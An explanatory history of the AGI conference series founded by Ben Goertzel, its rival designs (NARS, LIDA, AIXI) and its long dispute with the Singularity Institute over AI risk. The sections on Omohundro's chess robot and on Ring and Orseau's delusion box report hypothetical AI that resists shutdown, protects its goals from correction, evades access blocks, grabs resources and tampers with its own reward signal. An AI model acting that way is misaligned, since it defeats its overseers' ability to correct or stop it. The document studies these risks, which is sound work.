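# The AGI Conference Series and Ben Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Community

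## How the conference began and what its founders wanted to build

The Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has met every year since 2008 to discuss research on machines that could learn and act across many kinds of task at about human level or beyond. The AGI Society, a small American nonprofit, runs the series. Ben Goertzel, the mathematician and software entrepreneur who did most to start the conference, chairs the Society's board. Few AI researchers in the 2000s worked openly towards AGI, and the conference brought together many of those who did. Its proceedings also included early mathematical papers on how a very capable AI might go wrong. Several regular attendees argued for years with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and that shifted some years later to studying its safety.

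### The complaint about narrow AI

AI research began in the 1950s with the aim of building a thinking machine. According to Pei Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), mainstream researchers retreated from that aim in the 1970s and 1980s and turned to problems in single domains, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, was Goertzel's closest partner in the early meetings and has maintained the introduction for almost two decades.

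Goertzel called the result "narrow AI", a term he remembered picking up from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil (Goertzel, 2007). The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another was the Stanford car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American government race for driverless vehicles. Goertzel admired both, but each did one thing very well and had no understanding of context.

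In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel objected more to an assumption they saw behind most AI research than to such programs themselves. The assumption was that solving enough small problems in isolation would go a long way towards building a whole mind. They granted that this was true "to a certain extent", but argued that the best way to build one faculty by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

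Pennachin and Goertzel's own survey of past work shows how hard the point was to prove. The General Problem Solver, an early program, broke goals into subgoals small enough for simple rules of thumb to handle. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them. From the mid-1980s on, trained staff on the Cyc project entered common sense into a computer as logical formulas, which Pennachin and Goertzel judged to cover only a small part of what a mind needs. Both projects were ambitious and general, and both had failed. The historical record therefore counted against such projects about as much as against narrow ones, and the two editors offered no experiment that could distinguish the cases. They acknowledged that none of the approaches in their book had yet been "terribly successful" and that many of the contributors had to be wrong, since their designs contradicted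 one another.

The founders wanted an AGI that could solve problems without being restricted to a domain, in the same sense that a human can. It should probably also have some specialities, and use its general and special abilities together. It should learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem as it gains experience. Goertzel compared this to a traveller who arrives in a new country and picks up the language and customs. An AGI should be able to work out the rules of a game by watching it played a few times, unlike a narrow program, which plays the game its programmers chose.

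### Where the name came from

Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer and colleague, were editing a book of chapters on ambitious AI projects. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people because narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

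Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, wrote that he did not especially like the phrase but thought the alternatives were worse. Kurzweil's "strong AI" implied that all other AI was weak, which was a poor description of Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a different idea, that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Another advantage of "general intelligence" was that it recalled the *g* factor, which psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel conceded that "general" is too strong a word, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

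The contributors wrote most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003, but Springer did not publish the book until November 2006. In the publisher's description, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they would "christen" it.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the phrase earlier, in a 1997 paper on future warfare. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that automated arms production could destabilise relations between rival powers. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system did not need to be conscious, as long as it could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

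Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the name had begun to spread, and met Gubrud at the second conference. Goertzel's 2011 post dates that meeting to 2010, but the second conference, AGI-09, took place in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009 (Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter, 2009). Gubrud was the first to use the term in print, Legg suggested it again about five years later, and Goertzel popularized it.

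### Bethesda, 2006

By his own account, one of Goertzel's main goals in the early days was to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. He did not set out to found a community. He described his early goals in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the renamed Singularity Institute (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Muehlhauser 2013).

The push to organise came from Bruce Klein, a futurist whose overriding interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that an AGI could solve the biology of ageing, and in 2005 Klein began looking for investors. After some months without success, he concluded that the subject needed a higher profile first. So he and Goertzel held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, just outside Washington, on 20 and 21 May 2006. To attract the right people, they made it free and paid the costs themselves, with Klein paying the larger share. About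 forty researchers attended, by Wang's count.

Goertzel called the workshop probably the first large "collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM attended alongside Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve artificial brains in hardware. The gap between the camps turned out to be small, and Goertzel came away convinced that many academics hid their AGI ambitions to protect their reputations. The blogger LaBlogga (2006) was less impressed. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, which compared the workshop with a Singularity Summit at Stanford the week before, LaBlogga complained that people thought in silos, shared little vocabulary and had a theorist's reluctance to act.

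The resulting volume, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), supports some of both impressions. Legg and Marcus Hutter, then his doctoral supervisor, contributed a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence. Richard Loosemore argued that nobody can derive the overall behaviour of a complex system from its local rules, so AI researchers would have to experiment systematically to find out which mechanisms produce intelligence. Goertzel's team reported an experiment in which it used a form of probabilistic logic, with repeated partial rewards, to teach a simulated agent to play fetch. In the preface Goertzel saw "significant movement toward practical realization" since the earlier book, though a game of fetch in a simple virtual world was still a long way from the goal.

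The computer science bibliography dblp lists two panel discussions in *AGI 2006*, one of them on responsible AGI. In the other, eight speakers, including Franklin, Wang, Adams and Goertzel, discussed what the bottlenecks were and how soon AGI would come. According to a viewer's summary of the video, *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*, the speakers blamed a lack of money and people, awkward programming languages, and toy problems too dull to persuade investors. They also raised the more basic problem that nobody could say exactly what the goal was. Their predictions for AGI's arrival ranged from within ten years to near the end of the century. When someone asked whether the field had become a science yet, the only panellist to reply said that it had always been engineering.

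### Memphis, 2008

The first full conference, AGI-08, met at Franklin's university from 1 to 3 March 2008. The AGI-08 paper list has 32 full papers, nine position statements and nine papers from a workshop on ethics and the future held after the main program. Goertzel had written personally to researchers he thought likely to be sympathetic, including some he didn't know, and insisted that the conference favour no particular approach. He told Muehlhauser in the interview that this neutrality distinguished the conference from earlier discussions of human-level AI, which had tended to tie the goal to one method.

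The program was accordingly broad. John Laird presented additions to Soar, a long-running cognitive architecture (a design for a whole mind that combines memory, reasoning, learning and action). Soar had used only symbols, and Laird was adding other kinds of representation, new learning mechanisms and long-term memories. Selmer Bringsjord's group showed Eddie, a character in the virtual world Second Life who could reason about his own beliefs in a way that matched four-year-old children. De Garis described a Chinese grant of three million yuan for a robot brain of about 15,000 small neural networks, each to be evolved separately.

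Brian Milch's abstract in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, the proceedings that Wang, Goertzel and Franklin edited, now looks more far-sighted than the other contributions. Milch argued that a system with human-level performance on open-ended tasks would need a vast store of knowledge, and that the most feasible way to supply it was to have the system learn from the text, images and video already online. He had Bayesian probability models in mind, not the large neural networks that later did something similar. The AGI-08 schedule listed his talk in the session on learning and gave it no special prominence.

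### Three designs for a mind

The participants had no agreed method, so they needed a way to compare designs. At the 2006 workshop, Franklin proposed that his own architecture, LIDA, could serve as a common framework. Goertzel drew up a list of questions that he, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich each answered for their own systems, including LIDA and Wang's NARS. Hutter's AIXI was not in the comparison because it was a mathematical model that no one could run as a program, but it influenced the conference's theory more than either LIDA or NARS.

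Wang's design starts from a definition of intelligence, which *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* states as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A mind never knows enough, never has time to consult everything it does know, and may face new questions at any moment. Every belief in such a system must be open to revision, so Wang called the design a Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS).

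NARS attaches two numbers to every belief. Let w be the total amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ the part that supports it. The first number is the frequency, the share of the evidence in favour:

f = w⁺ / w

The second is the confidence, which depends only on how much evidence there is:

c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, often 1. Suppose the system has met four ravens and three were black. For "ravens are black", f is 3/4, or 0.75, and with k = 1, c is 4/5, or 0.8. One more raven will move the frequency either down to 3/5 or up to 4/5, a range of 0.2, which equals 1 − c. In general, 1 − c is the width of the range of frequencies possible after the next k pieces of evidence.

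If the system had observed 400 ravens, 300 of them black, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be about 0.998. A single probability of 0.75 would not show that difference. NARS adds up evidence from separate sources. If three of the first four ravens were black and the next four are all black, the total is seven out of eight, which gives a frequency of 0.875 and a confidence of about 0.89. Confidence never reaches 1. When NARS chains two beliefs by deduction, the conclusion's confidence is no higher than that of the less confident premise. Because its time is limited, the system works on its most urgent tasks and beliefs first and forgets some of the rest.

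Franklin modeled LIDA on human psychology. It builds on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete and the brain broadcasts the winner's content to all the others. Franklin hoped for a cognitive "theory of everything", and he built LIDA on a short cycle, the "cognitive atom", that the system repeats several times a second.

If a trolley rolls towards a robot running LIDA in a corridor, the robot's sensors deliver raw data, which detectors in perceptual memory turn into recognised items: trolley, moving, close. These items enter a workspace, where they join whatever is left from recent cycles and call up related memories, perhaps of an earlier collision. Together they form a rough model of the situation. Small programs, each searching for one kind of content, then gather pieces of that model into competing coalitions. LIDA broadcasts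 the coalition with the highest activation, in this case the one about the approaching trolley, to every module. Franklin called this step "consciousness".

The broadcast prompts the various memories to update, which is how LIDA learns. It also activates schemes in procedural memory, each of which pairs a context and an action with an expected result. Several schemes may fit the situation, such as stopping, stepping aside or calling out. An action-selection module chooses one, the robot steps aside, and new sensory data starts the next cycle. Deliberate planning takes many cycles.

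At AGI-08, David Friedlander and Franklin used the LIDA model to explain how an animal might attribute intentions to another, with an example from an experiment on monkeys. They described how a computer could implement the explanation but did not show one doing so. Much of LIDA's appeal at this stage was as a detailed theory.

Hutter took the opposite approach with AIXI, a model of what a perfect agent would do with unlimited computing power. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Each time the agent acts, the environment then sends back an observation and a numerical reward. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for an agent to maximize. For AIXI, that number is the total reward over its lifetime.

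The agent does not know which environment it is in, so AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. AIXI then finds the course of action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture, takes the first step, and repeats the calculation when it receives the next observation and reward.

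Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence for any agent, which they published in full in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The symbol π is the agent, or strictly its rule for choosing actions. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

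If there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one would score about 0.106, while an agent with those results reversed would score 0.05. Simpler environments count for more, but because the sum covers infinitely many, an agent must do well in many of them to get a high score. A chess program that earns almost nothing outside chess would score badly.

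Nobody can compute Υ or run AIXI exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Υ also depends somewhat on the programming language used to count the bits. Goertzel objected that a theory that needs more computing power than the physical universe contains may be philosophically important but is not much use for building anything. Hutter had already defined a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. At AGI-08, Sergey Pankov proposed another approximation, which samples programs at random according to their weight instead of trying them all.

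These designs differ over what the "general" in AGI means. For AIXI, it means covering every computable problem. For NARS, it means being able to try any problem the system can represent, with no promise of success. For LIDA, it means covering the range of things human minds do. Wang and Hutter disagree most about limited computing power. Hutter treats it as a practical obstacle to address after defining intelligence, whereas Wang defines intelligence by it, so an agent with unlimited resources would not need intelligence. AIXI also depends on one consistent assignment of probabilities to all possible worlds, which Wang doubts a system short of time could ever maintain.

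Wang argues that the best way to reach one of the field's several goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. If he is right, the people the conference brought together shared a complaint more than a project. Wang and Goertzel later wrote a joint definition of AGI in *Introduction*, which they qualified with "roughly speaking".

### The Society and its journal

The series ran for three years without a permanent organisation behind it. The organisers then formed the AGI Society, a Delaware nonprofit, and its first board took office in September 2011. The society's *Governance* page lists the board's eight members, with Goertzel as chair, Wang as vice chair, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach as secretary and the mathematician Matt Iklé as treasurer. Hutter was also a member, so the board included researchers behind two of the rival designs. All six directors on the society's *Leadership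 & Board* page were among the original eight.

The Society also owns the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which started in 2009 with Wang as editor and has been less active than the conferences. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Wang had chosen quality over quantity, and that the journal still needed to be listed in the Science Citation Index because many universities give staff credit only for papers in listed journals. Goertzel put his own time into the conferences, which seemed better at connecting people.

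IOS Press published the proceedings of AGI-08, Atlantis Press published those of AGI-09, and Springer later took over. The conference soon met outside the United States, in Lugano in 2010, Oxford in 2012 and Beijing in 2013, and later in Melbourne, Prague and Shenzhen. Reykjavík University hosted it in 2025 and San Francisco State University in 2026.

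## The dispute with the Singularity Institute over dangerous AI, 2006 to 2012

Safety was on the program from the first meeting, the 2006 workshop in Bethesda, where Yudkowsky joined a panel listed in the proceedings as *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues, 2006). The other five panellists included de Garis and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel had known each other since the late 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a New York company where Goertzel was trying to build AGI, and urged him to stop or at least to think much harder about safety. He also showed Goertzel a programming language he was designing for an AGI of his own. Goertzel described the visit in his 2025 essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* as an early example of a contradiction he thought Yudkowsky never resolved. By 2001 Yudkowsky was using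 the term "Friendly AI" for the kind of AI he wanted, designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself.

AGI-08 included a workshop on ethics and the future because the organisers thought futurists often discussed the implications of AGI without knowing enough about the technical work. De Garis spoke on "The Artilect War", his name for a conflict he predicted over whether to build godlike machines. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology and AI researcher, spoke on "Engineering Utopia". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk that proved the most influential of the day.

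### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, he called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

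The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) begins by defining an intelligent system broadly, as anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever the system is made of. A powerful system can change its own software or hardware. A chess robot with a better algorithm would play every later game better, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. Programmers could block its access to its own code, but the robot would treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved program.

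The robot also takes a risk when it changes itself. If a modification altered its goal slightly, all its later behaviour would be worse by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study itself in detail and state its goals precisely. Once it has more than one goal, such as playing both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh them, and a utility function does this.

Omohundro supported this step with the expected utility theorem from economics. On his reading, an agent must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, or it can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without being better off. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that examines its own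 design could look for all of its weaknesses.

A robot that now values chess would expect to play less of it if someone rewrote its utility function, so it has reason to protect that function. It also has reason to protect itself, because it can't play chess if someone switches it off. Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes what self-protection might involve, including keeping spare copies of data in separate places and defending against intrusion and deception. More space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so the robot has reason to acquire them too, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who loses them.

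Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a system will preserve its utility function. All of them arise because the function is physically stored somewhere.

- The function might refer to itself. If it rewards the system for every moment that the stored function reads zero, the system does best by overwriting it. Omohundro thought nobody would want to design such a system.
- The function might take up a lot of storage, and the system might delete parts that it never expects to use. He thought this unlikely too.
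- The system might gain by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to its rivals, since a credible threat deters attack. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute.

Omohundro treated wireheading, where an agent interferes with its own reward signal, as a matter of how the goal is worded. A game-playing robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins can simply raise the count, but it gains nothing by doing so if the goal refers to real games. This argument is correct but incomplete, because a robot knows about real games only through its sensors and memory, and Omohundro did not explain how to write a goal that refers to anything beyond them.

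The whole argument assumes a system that plans well and judges its plans by one consistent set of preferences. Omohundro gave reasons why a self-improving system would move towards that ideal, but he had no example of a system that had done so. Wang's doubts about whether a mind with limited time can be consistent also apply here.

A year later, AGI-09's *The Future of AI* workshop also took up more practical questions, with announced talks on the economics of AI and on how people would earn a living if machines did all the jobs. The announcement also listed a panel on "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability.

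### Goertzel's post at the Institute

The two organisations were still allies in 2008, when the Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began with Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute while it was paying for the project. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of the Institute. OpenCog no longer fitted the Institute's plans, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He still held that role in June 2011, according to the introduction to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), an interview on the news site Phys.org.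 Goertzel's 2025 essay dates the research post to the "early aughts", but the 2010 account was written much closer to the events.

In September 2008 Yudkowsky bluntly assessed the people Goertzel was bringing together in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, an essay now on the forum LessWrong. He placed the average attendee of an AGI conference "one level up" from the average attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but below leading AI figures such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He named Omohundro as an exception. He also recalled meeting a researcher at lunch who ran a funded AGI project at a large corporation and turned out to be a creationist. He argued that people as able as Norvig understood how hard AGI was and chose other work, so the field was left to people who didn't understand the difficulty.

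These were personal impressions, and he offered no way to check them. His complaint about method had more substance. He wrote that nearly everyone in the field was rushing to write code without first looking for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable. He did not think any of them was dangerous alone, but wrote that "only the mob of them is dangerous", because a community can share partial successes and accumulate hacks. The conference was meant to help researchers learn from one another in this way.

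### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about OpenCog, and people influenced by the Institute filled the comments. Several told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. Goertzel replied on 29 October with the Scary Idea essay.

Goertzel was disputing the idea that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably cause human extinction. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but objected to the jump from "could" to "very probably". He had not found a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four claims he had often heard from people around the Institute.

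One claim was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be indifferent to humans. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. A second claim was that human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly human values could soon end up with no respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.

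Institute supporters also held that a hard takeoff was fairly likely once an AGI reached a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. Finally, supporters claimed that a hard takeoff from any design not proved Friendly would probably end badly for humans. Goertzel had no firm view on this, and expected the probability to depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover only by experimenting with early systems.

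He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about a computer program applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists revise their theories. Such a proof also needs an exact definition of "safe" or "friendly", which nobody has. Besides, he suspected that any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might keep its original goals while improving itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

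Goertzel wanted to start with artificial toddlers, household robots and game characters, study their ethics and intelligence, and build a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and prevent other dangerous technologies. Waiting also had a drawback, since people were dying of diseases that an AGI might cure. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people with early AGIs than about hard takeoffs.

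Goertzel's plan depends heavily on his view of timing. Researchers can study early systems and decide later if those systems cannot improve suddenly, but if one of them can, the experiment itself is dangerous. He expected improvement to be gradual but gave very little argument for it.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser, who was already running the Institute, debated Goertzel in writing from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the Institute gave to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the odds against a random mind being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with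 a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and raise it with care. She then argued only that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high.

Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting that it was an intuition. He agreed that the idea was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working it through.

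A reader who commented under the dialogue thought the argument was already simple. A hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful, and its goals become fixed in the process. Unless those goals include everything that matters to humans, the result is terrible, and an AI has little chance of arriving at human values by itself. Goertzel's reply to Salamon does not refute this version, which assumes only that the AI's design misses something important, not that someone picks a mind at random. The argument still depends on a hard takeoff and on the claim that narrowly missing human values would be about as bad as missing them completely.

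The two men then discussed Omohundro's drives. Goertzel thought the argument worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, as in evolution. Muehlhauser replied in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that the argument had never needed competition, and Omohundro's AGI-08 talk supports him. Omohundro used markets and evolution as comparisons, but his chess robot has reason to avoid being switched off even if it is the only AI in the world.

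Muehlhauser preferred a newer statement of the case by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He also defended the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Goertzel accepted that orthogonality might be true in principle but thought it mattered little, proposing that in practice intelligence and goals are "highly and subtly interdependent". He thought a superintelligence set to compute the digits of pi, or to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, would very likely drift towards a less stupid goal as it interacted with the world.

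Muehlhauser saw no reason why an AGI would abandon its goal, since a system that judges its options by its current goal has a reason to keep it. He also argued that intelligent systems make plans and do not just follow fixed rules, so a superhuman AGI would find ways around any rules that programmers added to restrain it. On the example of pi, one commenter replied that humans already spend happy careers calculating it, designing algorithms and building supercomputers along the way.

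Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument that an AI's goals would drift. Such an argument would not clearly have helped his case, because interaction with the world might wear away a kind goal as well as a stupid one. He would still have needed a reason to expect the change to favour humanity, and his suggestion that a stupid goal would be out of harmony with the cosmos was not such a reason.

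In his closing remarks, Goertzel wrote that both sides held intuitions much stronger than their arguments for them. He included his own belief that OpenCog could become a benevolent human-level intelligence. But he thought a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's work takes a very strong argument or a lot of public fear.

### Open code and taught values

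While the dialogue was under way, Goertzel and his OpenCog colleague Joel Pitt published a fuller alternative, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They gave up on guaranteeing that AGI would be friendly and looked for ways to make it more likely.

They preferred open development partly because they distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Outsiders can find flaws in public code, and a secret project can still be stolen, taken over or betrayed by one of its members. They conceded that terrorists could copy an open project, and they did not claim to have settled the matter.

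The teaching would be a little like raising a child. An AGI would control a character in a virtual world, where human teachers would reward it or scold it for its choices and explain why. It would also watch how the teachers treated other people. It would learn to share before it was given abstract lessons about justice. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the system to use several kinds of memory, so that it could recall similar past cases, form good habits, reason from principles and register other people's feelings.

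Goertzel and Pitt did not want to copy human motivation, because power often corrupts humans. They thought an AGI should have a few stable top-level goals and derive most of its activity from them. This seems at odds with what Goertzel told Muehlhauser about goals drifting in contact with the world. To make each goal harder to dislodge, Goertzel and Pitt proposed embedding it in a network of related concepts.

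They also proposed that any early self-improvement should be slow and involve many people, and that a community of AGIs could correct a member that went wrong, though they admitted this would not work if one member had a hard takeoff. Most surprisingly, they proposed developing AGI sooner, arguing that weaker computers and tools would slow progress and leave more time for ethics to keep up. This reasoning holds only if an early start would not also speed up the later stages, when the tools are better.

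Little of this existed yet. The OpenCog characters of the time had goals such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

### Oxford, 2012

The two sides still met despite the argument. AGI-12 took place in Oxford in December 2012, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute organised a companion conference there, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December. In the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), the philosopher Vincent Müller, one of the organisers, credited the AGI community with starting the connection. About 150 people attended the main AGI meeting, and by his account the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts.

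The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave keynotes. Omohundro used the chess robot example again and called for formal proofs that systems are safe. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions about AI, including Omohundro's, and judged them poor, especially the optimistic ones. In the resulting journal issue, Goertzel published a paper on how GOLEM might preserve benevolent goals as it improved itself. This was close to the problem the Institute wanted people to work on.

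Müller was unsure how much anyone could achieve. Researchers were discussing the risks of something whose form they did not know, and he feared their work might look more like "theological speculation" than science.

The Singularity Institute had offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper at either meeting on safe designs or goals for AGI. "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had spoken at the AGI-08 workshop, won the prize. The Institute reported the award in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (Singularity Institute, 2012), where it also named Hibbard a research associate and announced that it would spend much more of its money on research. It later published its own technical papers at the AGI conferences.

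### Goertzel's view in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the renamed Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel responded that autumn with the essay recalling the Webmind visit. Once again he granted that nobody can rule out extinction but denied that it was likely. He described the essay as having "largely the same upshot" as his 2010 response.

He cited new evidence that intelligence and values are connected in practice. Developers can influence how large language models behave through training, he wrote, and mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. Neither example weakens the orthogonality thesis much. If training can push a model's values in different directions without changing its capability, that suggests the two are separable. Mammals evolved to care for their young, and engineers may build an AGI with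 no such history.

Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that the book's claim is narrower and concerns superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel does not expect language models to become AGI, and his own system, Hyperon, has a different design that he hopes will make it more capable of reflection and moral agency.

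Goertzel's position has changed more in emphasis than in substance. In 2010 he was "not terribly certain" that intelligence brings concern for others. In 2025 he wrote that a self-improving intelligence would "naturally tend toward complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability". He has extended his case for open source, and now argues that thousands or millions of people should build and govern AGI. He is trying to put this into practice through SingularityNET, his decentralised AI platform. He expects human-level AGI around 2029 or a little earlier, and worries about the years just after it, when lost jobs could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns before poorer countries can afford a basic income. In 2010 he saw a pause as one choice humanity might make after studying early AGIs. By 2025 he considered a halt "next to impossible" and thought the fear of extinction might do harm by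 driving the work underground or leaving a small elite in control of it.

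## Mathematical papers on AI safety in the proceedings, 2011 to 2020

Omohundro's argument about the chess robot was informal. From 2011 on, several researchers used the mathematics of AIXI to ask similar questions about what an ideal agent would do if it could interfere with its own reward, senses or goals. The AGI conference published much of this work, starting with AGI-11 in Mountain View, California.

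Papers on AI safety were a small part of the program. Reviewers for AGI-11 accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. At least three of those 54, or about 6%, dealt with agents that might subvert their own goals: two by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Orseau and Ring's papers opened the volume and won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. At least two safety papers appeared at AGI-16, again at the front of the volume. According to dblp, Orseau also co-edited the AGI-14 proceedings, and Tom Everitt, the first author of those two AGI-16 papers, co-edited the AGI-17 proceedings.

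### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI that could tamper with their own input. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment that represents the real world. At each step the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the observation the environment returns, and the agent receives only the output. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to return any observation. A real machine might get the same effect by reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

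Ring and Orseau then asked which of four agents would use the box. All four plan perfectly, but they count different things as success.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can set the box to report a reward of 1 every time, but it has to learn that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to that, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

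p > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent switches by the time p passes about 0.67. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch but can't prevent it, unless that reward is already perfect.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds once, when its observations match some goal, and prefers to succeed early. If faking success is quicker than reaching the goal, it uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce something trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible and learns very little from observations it produced itself.

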